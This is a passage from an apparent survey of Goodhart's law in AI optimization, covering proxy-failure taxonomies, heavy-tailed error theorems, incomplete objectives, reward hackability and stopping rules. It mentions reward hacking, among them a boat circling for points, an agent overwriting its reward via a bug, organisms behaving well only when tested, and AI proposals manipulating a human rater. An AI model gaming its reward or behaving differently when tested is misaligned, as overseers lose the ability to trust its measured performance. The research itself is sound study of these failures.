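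Manheim replied that the 2018 paper had already acknowledged that the adversarial type was less clear and needed further work. He had since tried to classify failures that involve several agents, and had concluded that all of them are single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. The 2018 paper had also noted that agents can produce failures of any of the other types. If that is right, the adversarial type is a reason why a regressional, extremal or causal failure might happen, rather than a fourth way for a proxy to diverge from its goal. An opponent who picks the weakest point will make such a failure more likely and more damaging.

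Readers also had trouble separating the regressional type from the extremal. One asked Garrabrant whether extremal failure was a special case of regressional failure. He replied that it was not, although regressional failure is always present as well. Strong selection for U misses the option with the highest V even without the edge of the disc, but the edge causes such selection to reduce V.

*A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* describes a case that is harder to classify. A person who gains power may notice that others agree with him more often, but their agreement is now weaker evidence that he is right. The post first classed this as adversarial, then as causal, then as regressional, and then as adversarial again. These categories have different remedies, so a person who cannot classify a failure does not know which advice to follow.

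### Matching the types to failures in AI

Krakovna and Kumar tried to connect the four types with an existing classification of AI safety problems. That scheme compares what the designer wants (the ideal specification), the objective the designer states (the design specification) and the objective the agent's behaviour reveals. They added two intermediate stages: the best objective the chosen mathematical form can express, and the code that runs.

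Regressional failure then occurs in the gap between what the designer wants and the best objective that can be expressed. Extremal failure occurs between that best objective and the stated one. It includes the racing boat that circled for points, because the score stopped tracking performance in the race once the agent left the kind of play that the score made sense for. It also includes side effects. An objective that leaves out a vase can be met equally well with the vase broken or whole, so many of the options that maximize the objective are bad. Causal failure occurs between the stated objective and the running code, where an agent can exploit a bug to overwrite its reward.

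The mapping connects each type to remedies that other researchers were already developing. Against extremal failure, for example, Krakovna and Kumar list quantilization, methods that avoid extrapolating from a stated reward, and penalties for large side effects. They were unsure how to classify a badly chosen mathematical form, which could cause extremal failures as well as regressional ones, and they could not find a single place for the adversarial type, since an opponent can exploit a gap at almost any stage. One of the two later wrote that connecting such maps seemed less valuable than expected because there had been little discussion.

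Later work classifies the failures differently. Mateusz's 2025 post *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* sorts them by what the optimizer gets wrong, which can be which variables affect which, the form of the relationship, or the distribution of the random parts. Extremal failure becomes an error about the form, and adversarial failure becomes one way for the environment to change between learning and acting. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sorts the failures of language models by what the system exploits, which may be surface features of answers, the model's internal representations, the evaluator or the surrounding environment. This is more useful to an engineer because it identifies the component that has to change.

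The four names have nevertheless lasted. Gao and colleagues used them to interpret their measured curves, and *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) still cites them as a way to separate harmless drift from optimization that searches for the gap between proxy and goal. Neither use is evidence that anybody chose a safer training method because of the taxonomy.

### Statements that could have been wrong

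Much of the taxonomy only names mechanisms. No observation could refute the claim that there are at least four, and almost any failure will fit one of them after the fact. Majka and El-Mhamdi say the taxonomy separates cases without fully formalizing the problem. This is fair, although the disc example and the small models in the 2018 paper go further than naming.

The disc example is mathematically correct, but as a forecast about learned scores it could have been wrong. It suggests that V rises and then falls as selection increases, whereas V might have kept rising, levelled off or fallen from the first step. The example does not predict where the peak will be in any real system, because that depends on the correlation and on an edge that nobody has seen. Researchers still learned from it which curve to look for, which they had not learned from the collected anecdotes.

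*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) claims that extremal failure tends to involve a sharp change in behaviour, often with little or no warning. This can happen when there is a change of regime, but it doesn't happen in the disc example. Going from a thousand samples to a hundred thousand lowers the average V there from about 2.1 to 1.7, and someone who measured V along the way would have time to stop. A designer who knows that a failure is extremal therefore still doesn't know whether the damage will be sudden or gradual, which is what they most need to know.

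They also proposed a rough order in which the types appear as optimization becomes more powerful: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. Ofria's digital organisms fit this order poorly. They were very simple, yet they evolved to behave well only when tested, which looks very much like the adversarial type. The order could still hold if thousands of generations of evolution count as powerful optimization, but it is hard to test without a way to compare the power of evolution with that of, say, a trained agent.

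The clearest mistake is the advice to choose the option with the highest score when noise is the only problem. Demski and Garrabrant themselves give a counterexample. The score is V plus an error, where V is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error is either +10 or −10 with equal probability. An option that scores 9 almost certainly has V = −1, and an option that scores −8 almost certainly has V = 2, so the option with the lower score is better. The remedy is to calculate the expected V for each score and choose the option where it is highest. This requires a trustworthy prior distribution for V and the error, and the calculation is often impractical.

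In this case the mistake lowers V only slightly. The top scorer among 100 options is the best of the fifty or so whose error was +10. Its V averages about 2.2, compared with 2.5 for the best of all 100. Other kinds of noise can do more damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that whether heavy selection is useless or harmful depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Garrabrant's post called X "some noise" and did not specify its distribution.

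## Selection on a noisy score: when more of it helps, stalls or harms

More than a decade before Garrabrant's post, the decision analysts Smith and Winkler (2006) calculated in *The Optimizer's Curse* how much an analyst overestimates the value of the option with the highest estimate. Garrabrant later described this overestimation under regressional failure. It occurs even if every estimate is right on average.

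In their simplest example, three options all have a true value of 0, and the errors in the estimates are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. The option with the highest estimate is then overestimated by 0.85 on average. With ten options the average overestimate is 1.54, and with a hundred it is about 2.5.

The overestimate shrinks as the gap between the options' true values grows. For two options whose true values are d apart, with the same errors, it averages 0.56·e^(−d²/4). That is 0.56 if they are equally good and 0.06 if d = 3, when the better option nearly always scores higher. Smith and Winkler found the same pattern by simulation. A mistake in their model made some of the published figures wrong, and they replaced them in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007).

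Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The analyst first states a prior, which describes how widely the true values of such options vary. The analyst then uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior with each estimate, and ranks the options by the revised estimates. If the prior and the assumed error sizes are correct, the revised estimate of the top-ranked option's value is right on average.

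The correction can also change which option wins. Suppose true values average 0 with a standard deviation of 5. Project A has an estimate of 10 with an error of standard deviation 10, and project B has an estimate of 6 with an error of standard deviation 2.5. The revised estimates are 2 for A and 4.8 for B. Garrabrant's advice to take the highest score would pick A, so even with normal errors that advice works only if the options are about equally noisy. If they are equally noisy, the correction shrinks every score by the same factor and the same option wins. When a reward model gives one number per answer, without an estimate of its own error, the correction therefore adds little except a more realistic estimate of the chosen answer's value.

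This advice was available to AI researchers by 2009. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post, takes a quotation and a figure from that year's edition of Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook. However, other researchers cited a similar paper, published a year after Smith and Winkler's, only three times in twenty years, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by an author of that paper.

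### Normal errors: more selection always helps

The shrinkage formula behind these figures takes only a few lines. Let V and X be independent and normal with mean 0, and let U = V + X. Look for a number k such that V − kU is uncorrelated with U. The covariance of V and U is Var(V), because X is independent of V, and the variance of U is Var(V) + Var(X). So Var(V) − k·(Var(V) + Var(X)) must be 0, which gives

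k = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

For normal variables, uncorrelated means independent, so V − kU averages 0 whatever the value of U, and the expected V at a given U is kU. If V and X have equal variances, an option with U = 4 has an expected V of 2. If X has three times the variance of V, an option with the same score has an expected V of only 1.

On average, V is then a fixed share of U, so it rises as long as U does. With both variances equal to 1, best-of-10 gives an average U of about 2.2 and an average V of about 1.1. Best-of-1,000 gives 4.6 and 2.3, and best-of-a-million gives 6.9 and 3.4. The designer gets half of the apparent improvement, but stronger selection never lowers average V.

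Overoptimization cannot happen in this model. Someone relying on it before 2022 would have correctly expected reward models to overrate the answers they selected, but wrongly expected V to keep rising.

### The same correlation with a heavier tail

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, 2023) starts from this reassuring result. Drake Thomas had once assumed that optimizing hard for any imperfect proxy would fail. He concluded from the normal model that such a proxy is "inefficient, but it's not doomed". He later decided that this was too optimistic, because the result depends on how quickly large errors become rare.

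To see why, keep V normal with variance 1 and change only the error. Let the chance that X is larger than x, in either direction, be 1/(1 + x)³, with positive and negative errors equally likely. This is a power law. It also has mean 0 and variance 1, so the correlation between U and V is 0.71 with either kind of error. The expected values of V are nevertheless very different:

| Proxy score U | Expected V, normal error | Expected V, power-law error |
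|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.53 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.14 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.19 |

Under the power law, an error X above 10 turns up about once in 2,700 options, while a V above 5 turns up about once in 3.5 million and a V above 10 essentially never. Almost every option with a score of 10 therefore has an ordinary V and a huge error. With normal errors, a score of 10 most likely comes from a V of about 5 and an X of about 5, because two fairly large values are then much more likely than one enormous value.

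At low scores, the power-law proxy is the better of the two because most of its errors are smaller than the normal proxy's. A designer who compared the proxies only up to U = 2 would choose the one that fails at higher scores.

### Two theorems about very high scores

Like Manheim and Garrabrant, Thomas and Kwa modelled optimization as keeping only the options whose score reaches a threshold t. They asked how the average V of those options changes as t grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) restated the results formally and includes a theorem on KL penalties.

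The heavy-tail theorem assumes that V and X are independent, that V has a finite mean, and that X is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. Subexponential means that when two independent errors X₁ and X₂ have a very large sum, it is nearly always because one of them is very large, so that P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/P(X > x) tends to 2 as x grows. Finally, the tail of V must be lighter than the tail of X by more than a linear factor, meaning that tᵖ·P(V > t)/P(X > t) tends to 0 for some p > 1. Under these conditions, as t grows, the average V among the options with U ≥ t tends to the average V of all options, so the gain in V from selecting on U tends to zero.

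Comparing two ordinary options at a threshold of 10 shows why. An option with V = 1 needs an error of at least 9 to pass, and an option with V = 0 needs an error of at least 10. Under the power law above, the better option is 1.33 times as likely to pass. At a threshold of 100 it is only 1.03 times as likely, so selection barely favors it. With normal errors, the better option is already about 15,000 times as likely to pass at a threshold of 10.

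The light-tail theorem covers errors for which P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to 0, such as normal and bounded errors. If X is independent of V, and V has a finite mean and no upper limit, the average V grows without limit as t rises, whatever the shape of V's tail. When both tails are heavy and V's is sufficiently heavier, the first theorem applies with V and X swapped, so very high scores come from V and the average error returns to its level without selection.

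Independence also ensures that selection does no worse on average than choosing an option at random, although stronger selection can lose earlier gains. For any fixed value of X, requiring U ≥ t means requiring V to reach some level, which can only raise the average V. In the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, one commenter therefore objected to calling an outcome no worse than the starting point "catastrophic Goodhart". The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting" in machine learning, and that a training method has failed if it leaves a model no better aligned than its base policy. That is reasonable for RLHF, but the theorem does not describe a system that does active harm.

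The posts appeared in May 2023, after Gao and colleagues had measured overoptimization and proved a special case of the light-tail theorem in an appendix. The tail results therefore offer an explanation for a decline researchers had already seen.

### Weak, strong and benign effects

El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked through a range of specific distributions to see how the correlation between U and V among the options with the top fraction α of scores changes as α shrinks. They call the effect weak if the correlation falls to zero and strong if it becomes negative. Their paper is dated October 2024, but the work is probably older, because according to a footnote, a passage about YouTube delayed the paper while one of them worked at Google.

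When V is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the average V of the selected options rises with the selection threshold until the threshold reaches 1, then stays exactly level. Exponential errors are memoryless, meaning that an error known to exceed 5 is as likely to exceed 6 as an error known to exceed 50 is to exceed 51. Raising the threshold beyond 1 therefore removes good and bad options in equal proportion. If the error's standard deviation is 1/256 of V's, the plateau is at about 0.999, so the designer loses very little.

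With the same V and a power-law error, the average V of the selected options rises as selection tightens, then falls sharply, and finally returns to its original value of one half. El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain why the correlation turns negative along the way. Under a power law, the average amount by which errors exceed a threshold is proportional to that threshold. A poor option needs a larger error than a good one to pass, so the poor options that pass tend to overshoot by more and end up with the highest scores.

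They also derive a rough limit on selection for power-law errors and a bounded goal. If the correlation between U and V is 0.99, V can start to fall once the designer keeps fewer than about the top 14% of options, though most of the gain may not be lost until selection is much stricter. Keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. If the errors are normal, a correlation of 0.99 keeps the score informative down to roughly one option in 50 billion. When V also follows a power law, with a lighter tail than the error's, the decline can start much later. In one of their examples, it starts only when the designer keeps about one option in four million.

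In their computations with log-normal errors, V appeared to rise, fall, and then rise again to a new high, but they warn that these computations may be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, V must eventually return to one half. Log-normal errors are subexponential and the goal in this case is bounded, so the heavy-tail theorem applies.

Majka and El-Mhamdi changed the definitions in 2025 to depend mainly on V itself. An effect is now benign if the correlation vanishes but V still goes to its maximum, weak if V stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong if V goes to its minimum. The same word can therefore describe different outcomes in the two papers:

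| Goal V and error X | V under growing selection | Term in 2024 | Term in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal, independent | Keeps rising | Weak | Benign |
| Bounded goal, exponential error, independent | Rises, then levels off | Weak | Weak |
| Bounded goal, power-law error, independent | Rises, then returns to its original average | Strong | Weak |
| Exponential goal, power-law error that is larger when V is low | Falls to its minimum | Strong | Strong |

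The newer terms are more useful to a designer, who cares more about V than about a correlation, but they still put a plateau at 99.9% of the maximum in the same class as the loss of every gain.

### When the error depends on the goal

Majka and El-Mhamdi also dropped the assumption that X is independent of V. For normal variables with variances a (for V) and b (for X) and covariance c, the average V above a high threshold m is approximately

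m·(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

With a = 4, b = 1 and no covariance, V is 80% of the threshold. If c = 1, V is 71% of the threshold because better options get more inflated scores. If c = −1.5, V is 125% of the threshold because the score understates the best options. The effect is benign in all three cases.

Their result requires V to vary more than the error. Without this condition, more selection can lower V without limit even when every tail is normal. For example, if a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the share is −25% and V falls in this way. But U and V are then negatively correlated from the start, so a designer who checked a modest sample of ordinary options would notice.

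In the harmful case, V follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and options with a low V tend to have much larger errors, so the errors as a whole follow a power law. As the threshold rises, the average V of the selected options falls towards 0, the lowest possible value. Majka and El-Mhamdi report that it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, which seems to reverse the earlier lesson only because they measure selection by the threshold. With a lighter tail, fewer options pass a given threshold, so the same threshold is a harsher selection. By their formulas, keeping the top fraction q leaves an average V of about q whatever the tail, so the top 1% of options have an average V of about 0.01. The dependence between V and X causes the harm in this model, and the tail's thickness only sets the score at which it appears.

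El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already shown that selection can do unlimited harm when the error depends on V. In their worst case, the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of V, so a designer who checked for bias and spread would find no problem. Only the tail of the error differs, and it is thickest where V is lowest. Very high scores therefore come mostly from options with very low V, and as selection gets stricter, the average V of the selected options goes to minus infinity.

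Light tails don't protect against this either if the error depends on V. One commenter on Thomas and Kwa's post proposed a normal V with variance 1 and an error that is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and exactly zero otherwise. The proxy is unbiased and measures excellent options perfectly, but a mediocre option with a lucky error reaches a score of 10 far more often than an option whose V is 10. As selection gets stronger, the average V of the selected options tends to 1, not to 0 as the commenter thought, because mediocre options near the top of the range need the least luck. V still stops improving, whereas it would have risen without limit if the noisy error had applied to every option.

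A small simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how such errors might arise without any random noise in the score. They compared 100,000 recommendation algorithms that differed only in how strongly they adjusted to a user's feedback. The proxy underestimated how far the user's taste would drift towards content already seen. Its correlation with the true goal, V, was 0.8, but the algorithm with the highest proxy score had a V of 986, while the best available algorithm had a V of 56,539.

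### Measuring the tail before it matters

The results give a designer two things to check, which are how the error behaves among the highest scores and whether it is larger for bad options. A correlation over ordinary options shows neither. Thomas and Kwa advise anyone who plans to generate proposals with an AI and select them by rating to have a reason to believe that the rater's errors are light-tailed, that training on ratings differs from selecting for high ones, or that dependence between V and X works in their favour. A commenter considered this close to no advice, because independence is so unrealistic that only the last two reasons remain. The advice still requires designers to state an assumption they usually leave unstated.

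Measuring the tail requires knowing V for rare options. In the power-law example, judging 300 options at random gives only about an 11% chance of seeing an error above 10, while a best-of-2,500 sample is more likely than not to contain one. Scoring the 2,500 options with the proxy and having people judge only the highest few takes fewer human judgments. If those few are no better than options with middling scores, the proxy has stopped working at that level of selection. A designer can run this test before release and catch the failure before the system is in use. But the test covers only what the base policy produces in a few thousand attempts, and reinforcement learning may find answers that the base policy would almost never produce.

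The tail of U is much easier to measure, since it needs no human judgement. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed U strongly suggests a light-tailed X, because otherwise two heavy tails would have to cancel out. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, though they accept that this is not proof. For example, a plan rated highly on a scale from 1 to 10 may still do unbounded harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that the upper tail of the error is then essentially the lower tail of V. Capping the score would make U look safe without making the worst options any rarer.

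Even a correct finding of light tails can mislead, because the theorems describe what happens in the limit. Suppose the power-law errors in the example could never exceed 20. The light-tail theorem would then apply, so V would eventually grow without limit. But V would still decline as the score rose from about 3 to nearly 20, and it would regain its earlier peak only when the designer kept roughly one option in several hundred thousand. Over most of the range that anyone would use, the advice that seems to follow from the theorem is therefore wrong.

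*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws the stronger conclusion that developers should accept a limit on optimization in principle. It argues that nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can know the tail of the error or find the breaking point in advance. But people who cannot define a good answer can still judge a particular one, and that is enough to estimate V over the range they sample. The paper also treats a thinner tail for the error than for the goal as necessary to avoid harm. It isn't necessary, because V keeps rising when the goal and the error are independent normal variables with equal variances, whose tails are equally thin. The paper's argument is stronger beyond the sampled range, where any estimate of the tail is an extrapolation.

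The theorems also assume a fixed pool of options whose errors are already set. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi call causality a central question for this line of work. A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's post gave the example of an expert who rates research proposals written by an AI. The expert's ratings may be a good guide to the quality of ordinary proposals, with errors that look like light-tailed noise. They would stop being a good guide if a proposal manipulated the expert with superhuman skill, and no sample of ordinary proposals would show how large the resulting errors could be.

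## Rewards that leave something out: three results on incomplete objectives

Besides failing through random error, a proxy can fail because it leaves out something people value, even if it measures everything else perfectly. Between 2020 and 2023, three theoretical papers examined when optimizing an incomplete or distorted reward does harm and what a designer could do about it.

### A shared budget and an omitted attribute

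Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, represent the world as a list of attributes that people care about. The true goal V increases with every attribute. A robot receives a proxy U that depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so once they run out the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot changes the world step by step, raising U to its maximum or, if U has no maximum, without limit.

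If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on a measured attribute and raise U, so the process would not have converged.

Suppose the robot divides a budget of 10 between two attributes, and each attribute's level is the natural logarithm of the amount spent on it. V is the sum of the two levels, and U is the level of the first attribute alone.

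| Spent on measured attribute | Spent on omitted attribute | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 2.30 | −4.61 |

Moving money to the measured attribute raises V at first, because that attribute was underfunded. V peaks at an even split and then falls. Between the last two rows, U rises by 0.01 while V falls by 4.6. As spending on the omitted attribute approaches zero, V falls without limit.

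The paper's main theorem gives the exact conditions for unlimited loss. For any level u, the feasible states with V of at least u must form a compact set. Loosely, going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or worse than u. Some omitted attribute must also have a low enough minimum value. Under these conditions, fully optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy brings V below u, regardless of which attributes the designer listed or which algorithm the robot uses.

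To prove this, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only the states where V is at least u. Compactness ensures that one of these has the highest U among them. From that state, the robot can still raise U by lowering an omitted attribute, so the states with the highest U overall have a V below u.

Both conditions matter in the example. If some rule kept at least 1 unit of spending on the omitted attribute, V could not end below 2.20. If the level of each attribute equalled the amount spent on it, V would be 10 however the robot divided the budget, and optimizing U would do no harm. The damage comes from diminishing returns. As the robot moves spending from the omitted attribute to the measured one, each further unit adds less to the measured attribute and takes more from the omitted one.

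This is worse than the outcome in the heavy-tail theorem, where V only falls back to the average it would have without selection. Here V can end far below where it started, even though the proxy contains no noise.

The loss is milder in the paper's own example, a recommender system with four attributes (ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being). V is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Maximizing only two of them raises each to about 7.1 and leaves the other two at zero, so V is 14.1, compared with 20 when all four are equal. The loss is limited because the constraint prevents any attribute from falling below −10.

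### Limiting the robot's impact, or changing its proxy

One remedy is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute at its current level. Any gain in U is then an equal gain in V, provided that U values the measured attributes correctly. In the example, a robot that starts with 2 and 8 could not improve anything, because the whole budget is in use. If it started with 2 and 5, it could spend the remaining 3 on the measured attribute and raise V from 2.30 to 3.22. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot leave alone a set of attributes that is large and probably unknown.

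Another remedy is for a person to watch the robot and regularly replace its proxy or switch it off. This doesn't help if the robot might waste resources, because the safest choice is then to switch it off immediately. The paper therefore assumes an efficient robot, which lowers omitted attributes only when that helps to raise measured ones. The person should build each new proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the increase in V per extra unit of resources. In the example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by the resources it receives, so the measured attribute starts at 0.5 and the omitted one at 0.125. U is therefore a good proxy until the split reaches 5 and 5, when the person has to step in.

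Small enough steps of this kind are guaranteed to raise V, provided the robot doesn't change the world faster than people can react and lets them change its proxy. If the two remedies are combined, so that each new proxy covers only the most and the least sensitive attributes and the robot holds the rest fixed, V converges to its best possible value.

The advice is hard to follow because the person must know at each step which attributes matter most. That may be feasible when the designer left out an attribute because it was hard to measure, like community well-being, but the advice doesn't help when nobody thought of the attribute.

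### Proxies that can never mislead

A more cautious designer might want a proxy that is safe whatever path the optimization takes. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022; also titled *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*) formalizes this idea. It calls the rewards U and V hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that U and V rank in opposite orders. Otherwise U and V are unhackable, even if one of them ranks two policies equally and the other does not.

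In their example, a robot can clean any of three rooms, and each clean room is worth 1 to the robot's owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, since the robot can never raise its proxy reward by cleaning fewer rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because a clean attic scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy can also be hackable because it ignores differences in value between rooms. If it rewards all three rooms equally, it is unhackable when their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is instead worth 3, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the other two rooms scores higher than cleaning the kitchen alone but is worth less.

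The safe cases are safe only if the robot never acts at random. For example, one proxy, U, rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom. A policy that cleans the attic with probability one half and otherwise does nothing averages 0.5 on both U and the true reward, V. A policy that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 on U and 1 on V. The first policy scores higher on U and the second scores higher on V, so the pair of rewards is hackable once the robot can act at random.

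Skalse and colleagues proved a general result for every environment with finitely many states and actions. Over the set of all stochastic policies (those that assign probabilities to actions), U and V are unhackable only if they rank every pair of policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. Any incomplete proxy that is useful can therefore mislead.

The proof is easiest for policies that can remember the past, because such a policy can toss a coin at the start and then follow one plan throughout. If U and V are unhackable, some policy is best on both and another is worst on both. Suppose a third policy lies 60% of the way from worst to best on V but 40% of the way on U. A policy that follows the best plan with probability one half, and the worst plan otherwise, lies at 50% on both. It is worse than the third policy on V and better on U, which contradicts the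 assumption that U and V are unhackable. So every policy must lie at the same point on both scales, and U and V rank all policies identically.

The argument for policies without memory is geometric. A policy's visit counts record how often, on average, it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Its total reward is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. Each reward therefore has a single uphill direction in the space of visit counts. If rewards U and V have different uphill directions, some small change of policy increases the total reward under U and decreases it under V. The set of policies only needs enough room for that change, meaning that it contains an open set.

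Many natural restrictions on the set of policies, such as keeping only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic ones, still rule out unhackable pairs of rewards unless the two are equivalent or one is constant. Skalse and colleagues argue that if the set is finite, every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither equivalent to it nor constant. To find one, they gradually rotate the direction in which V increases until two policies tie, just before their ranking would reverse. A tie does not count as a disagreement, so the pair is still unhackable at that point.

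*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to this second theorem, which holds only if the visit counts do not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a proxy that distinguishes them must either agree with V or reverse it. The same paper derives the impossibility theorem from a more general result that also covers agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment.

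Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers should use a learned reward to help find a policy in a controlled setting, then validate the policy before deploying it. Otherwise, designers must limit the set of policies, limit the optimization, or use methods that do not maximize a reward, such as imitation. Skalse and colleagues also doubt that a reward for a narrow task can avoid conflict with people's broader values.

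"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" describes its own definition as arguably too strict. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if some policy would solve climate change while leaving the dishes dirty, although no robot is likely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. The definition also ignores the size of a disagreement between the proxy reward U and the true reward V. Suppose both rewards lie between 0 and 1, U is within 0.01 of V for every action in every state, and each step counts for 90% as much as the one before. Total rewards can then reach 10, but switching to a policy that scores higher on U can never lower the total for V by more than 0.2. Such a proxy is nearly harmless, even though the definition counts it as hackable. This is hard to achieve because the proxy must be this accurate everywhere, including in situations that the designer has never seen.

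*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to only two policies, a trusted reference policy and the best policy for the learned reward. It proves, under its assumptions, that the learned reward is not hackable relative to that pair. The result does not cover the policies in between, but it rules out ending training with a policy worse than the reference, which is the guarantee many designers want.

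### Where the path of improvement turns

Even a hackable proxy can be worth optimizing for a while. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues used the same visit counts to explain why V often rises before it falls. The visit counts of all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Optimizing U means moving through it as far as possible in the direction that increases U fastest.

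In the interior, the fastest way to raise U is to move straight in U's uphill direction. If the angle between that direction and V's uphill direction is less than 90°, V rises too. Eventually the path reaches a face, where the policy has completely stopped taking some action in some state. The path then has to turn and follow the face, which still raises U but may not raise V.

In two dimensions, suppose U points straight up and V leans 45° to the right. Moving one unit up raises U by 1 and V by 0.71. The path then meets a face that rises to the left at 30° above the horizontal. Moving two more units along this face raises U by another 1 but lowers V by 0.52, which removes most of V's earlier gain. If V leaned only 20° to the right, it would keep rising along the same face.

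The turn resembles the point in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model when the budget runs out. A student who stops wasting time learns more and gets better grades. Once no idle hours are left, the student may be able to raise those grades further only by replacing reading with cramming.

Each further turn brings the path closer to a right angle with U's direction, so U rises more slowly and V can fall more easily. This leads to a stopping rule for a designer who knows that the angle between U and V is at most θ. Let α be the angle between the current direction of movement and U. In the worst case, V lies on the far side of U, at an angle of α + θ from the movement, and it falls if that angle exceeds 90°. The designer should therefore stop when cos α drops below sin θ. In practice, the designer watches how much U rises per unit of change in the visit counts. On the face in the example, cos α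 is 0.5, so the rule stops the path when it reaches the face if θ = 45° (sin θ = 0.71) but lets it continue if θ = 20° (sin θ = 0.34).

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments, such as grids, decision trees and randomly generated problems with up to 512 states. They drew a true reward at random and mixed it with a second random reward to make proxies of varying quality. V rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Larger angles between U and V tended to produce larger drops, but the number of states made no significant difference. The 19.3% includes cases with tiny drops and depends on how the researchers generated the rewards, so designers can't use it to estimate how often a carefully chosen proxy will fail.

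The stopping rule prevented the drop in every case, but it usually gave up some true reward. With one of the two training methods, the losses were:

| Environment | Average loss of true reward | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random problems | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20% | 10% |
| Grids with rewarded end points | 29% | 21% |
| Grids with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36% |
| Grids with a cliff to avoid | 44% | 44% |

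These losses are high because the rule stops as soon as any reward within the angle θ would begin to fall, even if nearly all the others would keep rising. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding a decline is essential. They also outline a less wasteful version, in which the designer collects more information about V at each stopping point, which reduces θ, and then continues. If the estimates keep improving, this procedure ends at the best policy for V. It is close to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's changing proxy, but has the advantage of giving the designer a criterion for when to seek more information.

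### The measured curves and real training runs

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell presented their paper in 2020. Two years later, Gao and colleagues measured the overoptimization of reward models and noted that their curves looked very similar to those in the paper's toy example. The paper deserves credit for describing the shape in advance, as Garrabrant's disc example had done three years before it. But its theorem guarantees only that V eventually falls. Whether V rises first depends on the starting point, and the theorem does not locate the peak.

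The similar shape is also weak evidence for the paper's explanation, because no designer had omitted an attribute in these experiments. The gold reward model compared whole answers, so its labels reflected everything it rewarded. The proxies went wrong because they learned those labels imperfectly.

Skalse and colleagues published their paper about a month before the measurements. It includes a sketch of V rising and then collapsing, but the sketch is based on experiments others had already published. Their theorem is consistent with any measured curve, even one on which V never falls, because it shows only that some harmful change of policy exists. Karwowski and colleagues wrote a year after the measurements, so their geometry explains a pattern that was already known.

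The assumptions behind any of these results would be hard to check when training a language model. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's conditions concern the floors and returns of attributes the designer left out, and a designer cannot measure attributes nobody has identified. A team can still apply part of the advice to omissions it knows about. For example, if the reward does not cover factual accuracy, the team can measure accuracy separately during training and intervene when it starts to fall.

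The impossibility theorem does not strictly apply to the policies a language model can reach, although it seems to fit because these models choose each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a finite vocabulary. The theorem applies to sets of policies that contain an open set. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different texts of 100 tokens, and the space of all policies has at least that many dimensions. A network with a trillion parameters can represent only a thin slice of that space, and this slice contains no open set. Skalse and colleagues show that some infinite sets of this kind allow useful unhackable proxies and others do not.

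The stopping rule requires visit counts, which a team could only estimate roughly for a language model, and an upper limit on the angle θ. If the limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds and the result can be as bad as without the rule. Ratings of ordinary answers don't provide a safe limit, because θ gives equal weight to every action in every state, however rarely the current policy reaches that state. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty affected the gold reward much as early stopping would, but they could find where the gold reward peaked only because they could measure it. Without a trustworthy limit on θ, a team also has to measure V during training to know when to stop.

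## Reward-model overoptimization as measured, from 2018 to 2026

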